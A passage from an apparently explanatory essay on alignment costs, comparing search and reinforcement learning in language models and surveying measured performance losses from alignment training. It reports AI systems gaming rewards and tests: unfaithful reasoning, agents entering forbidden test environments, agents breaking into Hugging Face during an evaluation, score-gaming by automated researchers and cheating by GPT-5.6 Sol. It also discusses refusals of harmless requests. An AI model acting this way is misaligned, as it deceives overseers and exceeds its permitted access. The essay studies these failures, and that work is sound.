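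The researchers reported two obstacles. The first was that a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a player can continue a chess game. Choosing from 30 moves at each turn gives 27,000 sequences of three moves, while choosing from 100,000 tokens gives $10^{15}$ sequences of three tokens. They limited how far the search could extend each step, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre approach. The second obstacle was the value model, which has to estimate how promising a half-finished argument is. They could not train one well enough for the process to keep improving itself.

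The search can also be expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a tree search on one mathematics problem that used up to 20 million tokens per tree and cost about $100. Twenty million tokens is roughly 600 times the 32,768 that DeepSeek allowed for an answer in its evaluations. Part of the cost came from judging each step by completing the solution many times instead of using a trained value model.

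Guo and colleagues found that tree search could improve a finished model's answers when paired with a value model trained in advance, and they cautioned that their own failures did not rule it out for training. Later in 2025, *DeepSearch* (2025) put tree search back into training with verifiable rewards. Its search branches after every 256 tokens, up to about 64 times in one solution. Branching less often made correct solutions harder to find. How to search over text therefore remained an open question after DeepSeek gave up on its own attempt.

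In R1, written reasoning partly replaces the search that AlphaZero used. The model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, and it writes more on harder problems. This helps more than generating many separate answers. On the same high-school competition, R1 scored 79.8% with single attempts. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering, scored 9.3%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this only to 13.4%, because the model could not use one attempt to improve the next.

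A developer can read this reasoning, but it is a less complete record than a search tree, which lists every plan the system evaluated and the score of each. A model's text may leave out what determined its answer. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the correct answer in every example was "A". The models picked up the pattern and gave plausible reasons for choosing "A" even when it was wrong, without mentioning the pattern. DeepSeek edited its examples of reasoning to sound natural, partly because users like that, and warned that the style might lead users to trust the model too much. R1 writes "I" largely because of those examples.

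### Agents trained on long tasks

DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. Its developers expected to fix this in the next version, since building a training environment that includes tools is not hard. The agents of 2026 are language models that write some reasoning, issue a command, read the result and continue, sometimes for hours. An agent working on a computer can often run a command to see what it does, so it needs a learned world model less to predict the result.

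Long tasks make reinforcement learning slower. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps took about 198 hours, or 69 seconds each. If every attempt had taken an hour, the same number of steps would have taken more than 14 months, even with all the attempts in a step running at once. This was already a problem for DeepSeek in 2025. R1 achieved a rating of 2,029 in programming competitions, where tests run quickly, compared with 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3, but it solved only 49.2% of a set of real software problems, compared with V3's 42.0%. The researchers blamed slow evaluation, which had kept them from using much reinforcement learning on such problems. They proposed running evaluations in the background while training continued.

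Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which action deserved the reward. R1's algorithm gives one advantage to the whole answer. Suppose a developer trained a warehouse agent this way, and in one attempt it took 199 sensible actions and one bad one, editing the stock count to hide a missing pallet. If the final check relied on the stock count, the attempt would succeed and training would reinforce all 200 actions. An overseer who approved each action in advance would have rejected the edit, but would have had to judge 200 actions instead of one result.

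A mathematics model can only write an answer for a checker to read, but an agent with access to files and networks may be able to change what the checker reads or find out how the checker works. The reward then depends on something within the agent's reach, like the camera in the 2018 warehouse. Ngo and colleagues list an early case in which OpenAI's o1 got into parts of its test environment it was not meant to use and found information it needed for its task.

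A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated the incident with Redwood Research and found that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". The incident shows that agents built on language models can pursue a high score in ways nobody intended, as Christiano expected a powerful search over outcomes to do. Because it happened during an evaluation, it does not show which part of the agents' training led to this behaviour.

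### The systems side by side

| System | Where it selects for good outcomes | Who or what supplies the reward | Which failures of 2018 carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 design | A tree search at run time, and training that copies its results | A reward model fitted to people's scores of predicted observations | All three: plans that only look good, wrong goals, and reward-model errors |
| Language model with human feedback on diverse tasks | Training updates, and perhaps planning inside the network | People, reward models fitted to their judgments, and some automatic scores | All three |
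| Reasoning model with verifiable rewards | Training updates, and written reasoning at run time | A program that checks the answer, with learned reward models for other qualities | Wrong goals; the other two where checks are incomplete or a learned reward model takes over |
| Tool-using agent trained on long tasks | Training updates over whole tasks, and written reasoning between actions | Checks on the final result, and human or model judgments where no check exists | All three, with more ways to make a result look good because the agent can act on its surroundings |

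The later systems keep most of what came before. A tool-using agent is still a pretrained language model, and its developer may combine human feedback, answer checkers and long tasks. The rows differ mainly in the training that follows pretraining, so a safer version can start from the same pretrained model as its rival.

### What keeping pace now requires

Sharing the pretrained model removes the most compute-intensive requirement of the 2018 plan, which was to use amplification to build a world model that predicts as well as one trained directly on the data. Suppose pretraining takes 90 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10. If amplification multiplied the compute for pretraining by ten, the total would rise from 100 units to 910, a delay of about 16 months at the growth rate assumed earlier. If the developer instead kept the pretrained model and tripled the compute for reinforcement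 learning to get better judgments, the total would rise to 120 units, a delay of about six weeks.

The advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the budget. If each of the two stages costs 50 units, tripling spending on reinforcement learning doubles the total and delays the safe system by five months. Developers can limit the delay by leaving most reinforcement learning unchanged, such as training on mathematics problems with exact answers, and spending the extra money on tasks where a result can look better than it is.

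Christiano's plans in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had already moved in this direction. He wanted to improve feedback by combining human and AI work, and to make systems more robust through adversarial training. These correspond to the amplified reward model and the worst-case training of 2018. He did not mention an amplified world model, but he wanted work on cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users. A developer who keeps the ordinary pretrained model needs another way to solve that problem, because nobody built the model's knowledge out of steps a person can follow.

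Some of the work has become easier. The overseer and the system now share a language, so she can ask it questions and read a draft of its reasoning. She can also use copies of the same model as assistants, which was only a plan in 2018. A safety method that changes only the reward or the data can also use better pretraining algorithms as soon as competing methods do.

The search has become harder to control. Much of the selection now happens during training, before anyone uses the system, so a developer can no longer control it just by limiting the number of plans or inspecting the best ones. The developer can still stop training early, as DeepSeek did with its learned rewards, but the model then also learns less from those rewards.

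Developers also have to weigh careful judgment against checks that cost almost nothing. If a person had spent one minute on each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers, it would have taken about 89,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is nearly $1.8 million, about nine times the $202,000 that DeepSeek estimated for the computation in that stage of training. A learned reward model is far cheaper, since a minute on each of 66,000 pairs comes to 1,100 hours, or $22,000. But DeepSeek limited that kind of reward to 400 steps because longer training with it may lead to reward hacking. A safer developer therefore needs judgments that are nearly as cheap and much harder to exploit.

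## What alignment has cost in measured comparisons

Since 2021, researchers have compared language models with and without alignment training. Some found that the training made the models worse at their tasks, and others found that it made them better. Many of these results differ because the researchers used different unaligned models as the baseline.

### Three possible baselines

A pretrained model has only learned to predict text. A helpful-only model has also learned to follow instructions, but not to refuse harmful ones. The deployed model, which customers use, has learned to do both.

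In an invented example, warehouse staff send an assistant 100 requests, five of them harmful, such as how to disable a forklift's speed limiter. The pretrained model answers 40 requests well, because it often continues a question instead of answering it. The helpful-only model answers 90, including all five harmful ones. The deployed model refuses those five and one harmless request that it misunderstands, so it answers 84. Alignment therefore gained 44 answers compared with the pretrained model but lost six compared with the helpful-only model. If harmful requests are excluded, the loss is one answer in 85.

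A company that already sells an assistant usually compares a new safety measure with its current product. If the next version refuses two more harmless requests than the current one, the company counts those two refusals against the new measure, regardless of how much earlier training improved the assistant.

Researchers can express the difference in two ways. They can give both models the same computation $C$ and compare their scores, or they can fix a score $s$ and compare the computation each model needs to reach it:

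$$\text{performance lost} = S_U(C) - S_A(C), \qquad \text{overhead} = \frac{C_A(s)}{C_U(s)}$$

where $U$ is the unaligned model and $A$ the aligned one. A small loss in score can mean a large overhead. If ten times the computation raises a test score by only five points, making up a one-point loss takes 58% more computation, or a delay of about three and a half months at the growth rate assumed earlier. If it raises the score by 20 points, the same loss takes 12% more computation and less than a month. Most experiments report only scores, so their results can't be converted into delays without knowing how quickly the score rises with computation.

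### What the first experiments found

The simplest comparison tests the same model with and without an alignment prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate.

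On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting text, at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did, so that drop is weak evidence about the effect of alignment.

The prompt's length was another drawback, which the scores don't measure. At 4,600 words, it would take up roughly three quarters of the text the models could process at once. Askell and colleagues therefore trained models to behave as if the prompt were present. People who compared the two versions preferred the one with the actual prompt about 53% of the time. The researchers warned that stronger alignment methods might have greater drawbacks.

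OpenAI found larger losses when it trained InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people and then trained it against a reward model, and it became worse at several standard tests. To reduce these losses, they mixed GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. "Examples" means the prompt included some solved questions.

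| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions (SQuADv2), examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading questions, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reasoning about a passage, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
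| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The repair recovered the whole loss on reading questions with examples in the prompt, and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score. On DROP without examples in the prompt, it recovered only about 15% of the loss. Fine-tuning on human examples alone had already lowered the DROP score to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of that loss.

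The simpler remedy of penalising the model more heavily for moving away from GPT-3 did not restore the scores in tests on a smaller model, even at 100 times the usual penalty. When training ran twice as long with the original training text mixed in, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it.

The repair also reduced some of the benefits of alignment, a loss that the standard tests did not show. On a test of common misconceptions, one prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. With that prompt, 44% of GPT-3's replies were true, compared with 94% for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone and 61% for the repaired model. With a plainer prompt, the shares were 28%, 76% and 71%.

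Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT added less than 2% to the computation used in pretraining. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations per second for a day), while fine-tuning the largest model on examples took 4.9 and the final reinforcement learning took 60. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the extra computation amounts to a delay of about four days. Mixing in the original text doubled the training time. If it also doubled the computation, the mixing accounted for about 30 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, which is under 1% of pretraining. These figures leave out experimental runs and the cost of human data, so they are compatible with Leike's guess of 5 to 20% for the whole project.

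Alignment made GPT-3 much better at giving customers what they wanted. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was prompted to follow instructions, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from GPT-3 lacking such a prompt.

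### Helpful with and without harmless

Anthropic repeated the comparison with models of several sizes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between two answers. People picked the more helpful answer in some conversations, and the more harmful one in others where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, then trained language models to score well on them.

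Small models became worse at a range of standard tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it did. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses". They also noted that the 52-billion-parameter models had produced the conversations in the training data, so a small model had to learn from text unlike its own. The small models' losses may therefore have come from unsuitable data as well as size.

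Training on feedback about ordinary conversation also improved the large coding models, although almost none of that feedback concerned code. The gains were modest, and prompting an unaligned coding model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better. When the prompt contained faulty code, the aligned models had no advantage.

All of these results use a pretrained model as the baseline. The results differ when the baseline is a model trained only to be helpful, because refusing harmful requests can conflict with doing what the user asks. Reward models trained only on helpfulness were far worse than chance at recognising the less harmful answer, and those trained only on harmlessness were far worse than chance at recognising the more helpful one. A reward model trained on both could learn both, and language models trained against it were very helpful and much less harmful than helpful-only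 models.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also weakened as models grew. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, while the largest became only 1.5% less accurate. This fits Christiano's hope that the disadvantage of aligned systems would shrink as systems grew. But these figures measure only how well a reward model fits people's choices, on answers those people could judge for themselves.

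### Reasoning models

Regressions are a problem again with reasoning models, because later safety training can damage their ability to reason. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models that could already reason to refuse harmful requests, which made them safer but worse at reasoning tasks. The baseline was a capable reasoning model that had lost some of its caution, so it was closer to a helpful-only model than to a pretrained one.

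The order of training may explain part of the loss. If the safety examples contain short refusals, the model may learn to think less in general. A developer could then reduce the loss by mixing reasoning problems into the safety training, much as OpenAI mixed GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training. The result therefore applies to one training method, and a better method might cause a smaller loss.

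DeepSeek measured a smaller loss in performance when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. In tests with and without this reward, R1 kept its language consistent when rewarded, while its mathematics performance stayed about the same and its coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

Readable reasoning also helps an overseer, so this is one of the few measurements of how much transparency reduces performance. But the reward only made the model write in a single language. It didn't make the written reasoning a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, and a reward for that might reduce performance much more.

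### Approval against outcomes

The closest test so far of approval-based against outcome-based training is the 2025 study of MONA by Farquhar and colleagues. In one coding task, a language model was rewarded when its code passed tests it had written itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests. With MONA, the model earned less of that reward but wrote better programs.

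In the grid world with the camera, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and earned 1.91 points on average, ignoring the small penalty for each step. An agent that always behaved as intended would earn 1 point, or 48% less by the camera's count. If only intended behaviour counts as success, the ordinary agent succeeded in 7.7% of cases, and the agent that always behaved as intended would succeed in all of them.

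MONA improves the intended result but earns much less reward, so a developer who sees only the reward would conclude that it greatly reduces performance. The researchers could detect the improvement because they kept a separate measure of success that training never used.

The tasks in the MONA experiments also favour the method, because a hack was available and an overseer could recommend good actions in advance. To measure how much performance is lost by relying on approval, researchers would need tasks with no hack, where the best plan looks pointless to the overseer until it succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning should outperform MONA on those tasks, just as AlphaGo won with Move 37. The average performance loss depends on how often real work resembles the grid world rather than Go, which is unknown.

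### Automated researchers and a loose test of capability

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

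The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.82 would close 70% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, and uneven results lower that mean. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%.

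Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. On a separate test the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained baseline for all ten failures. This test matters because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the highest of that many noisy scores is likely to include some luck.

The agents also had to preserve capability. A separate program tested each model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It rejected a method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the old model's.

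This rule allowed sizeable losses. A model that passes 75% of 200 prompts has a confidence interval of about plus or minus six points, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 12 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that the test rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases. For five of the failures, it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. If alignment had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,024 times. The evidence is weaker than that because the cases shared prompts and some of the same models, so they were not independent. It still suggests that alignment reduced instruction-following, even though no single fall was large enough to fail the test. General knowledge held steady or improved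 in eight cases, and mathematics in seven. The reward-hacking method closed 96% of its safety gap but lowered the mathematics score by ten points.

Under the same rule, detecting a three-point drop would take about 3,200 prompts. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would take fewer. Either test would be more useful to a developer, who might abandon a product over a three-point drop.

The baseline models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and their developers had already trained them to follow instructions. The experiment therefore measures the loss from additional safety training and does not show whether the earlier training was worthwhile. Bai and colleagues warned that results from small models may not carry over to large ones, but the safety improvements did carry over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

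In a test closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It could only create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The researchers rejected attempts that made any of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or led it to refuse more harmless requests. They don't know whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now add much of a model's skill.

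Automation may reduce the development tax more clearly than the performance tax. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers who proposed rival methods received $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that people worked on. However, the agents could revise their methods after every result, while people submitted only one version of each idea.

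Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those retrained an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. Counting them as successes would have overstated the agents' ability to do alignment research.

### When cheating counts as performance

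When METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how it treated cheating. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

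An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. On tasks that take people 16 hours, a model solves 45% honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the other 35%. Its success rate is 45% if cheating is failure, 56% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 65% if cheating is success. To find the horizon $h$, the evaluator fits a curve such as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

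where $p$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 0.6$, the three success rates imply horizons of about 11, 24 and 45 hours. Success falls slowly with length on this curve, so a modest change in the rate moves the 50% point a long way.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that it would have solved those tasks honestly about as often as the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means.

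The three rules would give very different alignment taxes for a safe rival to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with the same honest ability that never cheats, and fails wherever GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, would have a horizon of 11.3 hours under every rule. Under the first rule, it would match GPT-5.6 Sol, so the alignment tax would be zero. Under the last, its horizon would be 24 times shorter. If horizons doubled every four months, it would be about 18 months behind, a longer delay than a tenfold overhead in computation would cause.

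METR does not consider the June figures robust and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The two larger numbers are therefore poor estimates of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, but much better evidence that a capability score can depend mainly on how the evaluator treats misbehaviour.

How to score cheating when measuring an alignment tax depends on what the work is for. A warehouse company that buys software to reduce damage gains nothing from a program that deletes the damage reports, so for its purposes cheating is failure. But if the company never discovers the deletions, it will buy the software that reports less damage, and a competitor whose program reports damage accurately will lose the contract. Christiano's race argument requires only an advantage in apparent performance, so an aligned system may have to compete with a rival's reported results, including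 any that are fake.

### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue that safety methods can make AI more capable, so competition would favour aligned systems. Their main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and more useful. If researchers found a technique that greatly reduced the danger and improved performance, companies would use it even without regulation or goodwill.

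The early experiments support part of this claim, and Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. The gains are real, but they were measured against pretrained models, which make poor products.

The comparisons also depend on what "aligned" means. Christiano wanted systems that try to do what people want and do not act against them when they have the chance, while customers want useful answers. A model can become more useful without becoming more aligned in Christiano's sense, and InstructGPT is an example. Its training data prioritized helpfulness to the user, and when someone asked how to steal from a grocery shop without being caught, it offered detailed suggestions. When Ouyang and colleagues told both models to be offensive, InstructGPT produced considerably more toxic text than GPT-3. In this respect it resembles a helpful-only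 model, so its popularity is weak evidence about how much usefulness a model loses by refusing harmful requests, and even weaker evidence about how much is lost by preventing deception.

A supporter could answer that following instructions is part of alignment, since a model that ignores its users isn't doing what they want. The pretrained model does fail at both. But the more important comparison is with a model that understands its users perfectly and serves some other goal whenever they cannot tell. Such a model could score just as well on every test described here.

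On Christiano's definition, the tax cannot be negative at all. He compared an aligned system with the best that anyone could build by any means, and the aligned systems are among those that people could build. Therefore

$$\max_{\text{all systems}} S \;\geq\; \max_{\text{aligned systems}} S$$

for whatever measure of performance $S$ one chooses. If the best system happens to be aligned, the tax is zero. A negative figure means that the researchers compared the aligned system with something weaker than the best alternative.

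The practical claim still holds despite this argument, because companies would adopt a technique whose benefits made up for its drawbacks. But a technique can help every system without narrowing the gap between aligned and unaligned ones. If it makes an aligned system 10% better and an unaligned one 20% better, developers who use it will report a negative alignment tax even though the aligned system has fallen further behind.

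### Tasks that nobody can grade

Every figure above depends on someone being able to judge the answer. A program checks a number against the solution, a person chooses the better of two replies, or researchers know where they planted the hack. People can't judge the work that worried Christiano most, so a plan that only looks good would get full marks. The measured tax on an honest system would then include the points a dishonest system gains by deception, as it does when cheating counts as success.

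The experiments also largely leave out the methods he proposed for such work. They measure the alignment tax of prompts, ordinary RLHF, refusal training, a language reward and approval of single steps. None compares a world model built by amplification with one trained directly, or trains a policy against descriptions of inputs that nobody can produce. Low taxes on testable methods are weak evidence about the tax on methods that nobody has built.

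The trend with model size is similarly limited. Between 2021 and 2022, alignment reduced performance less in larger models on several tests, but the people checking the models were still at least as capable as them on most of the questions. Alignment could become more expensive once models surpass the people checking them, because the developer would have to pay for a better overseer as well as more training.

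To measure how oversight affects performance and computation when a system knows more than its overseer, researchers could hide information from the overseer. They could give two teams the same model and the same hard tasks. One team would train the model on outcomes, and the other would use an assisted overseer who doesn't see the answers. The researchers, who have the answers, could then compare how much honest performance each team achieved and how much computation it used. This method would only work for tasks where someone other than the overseer already knows the answers.
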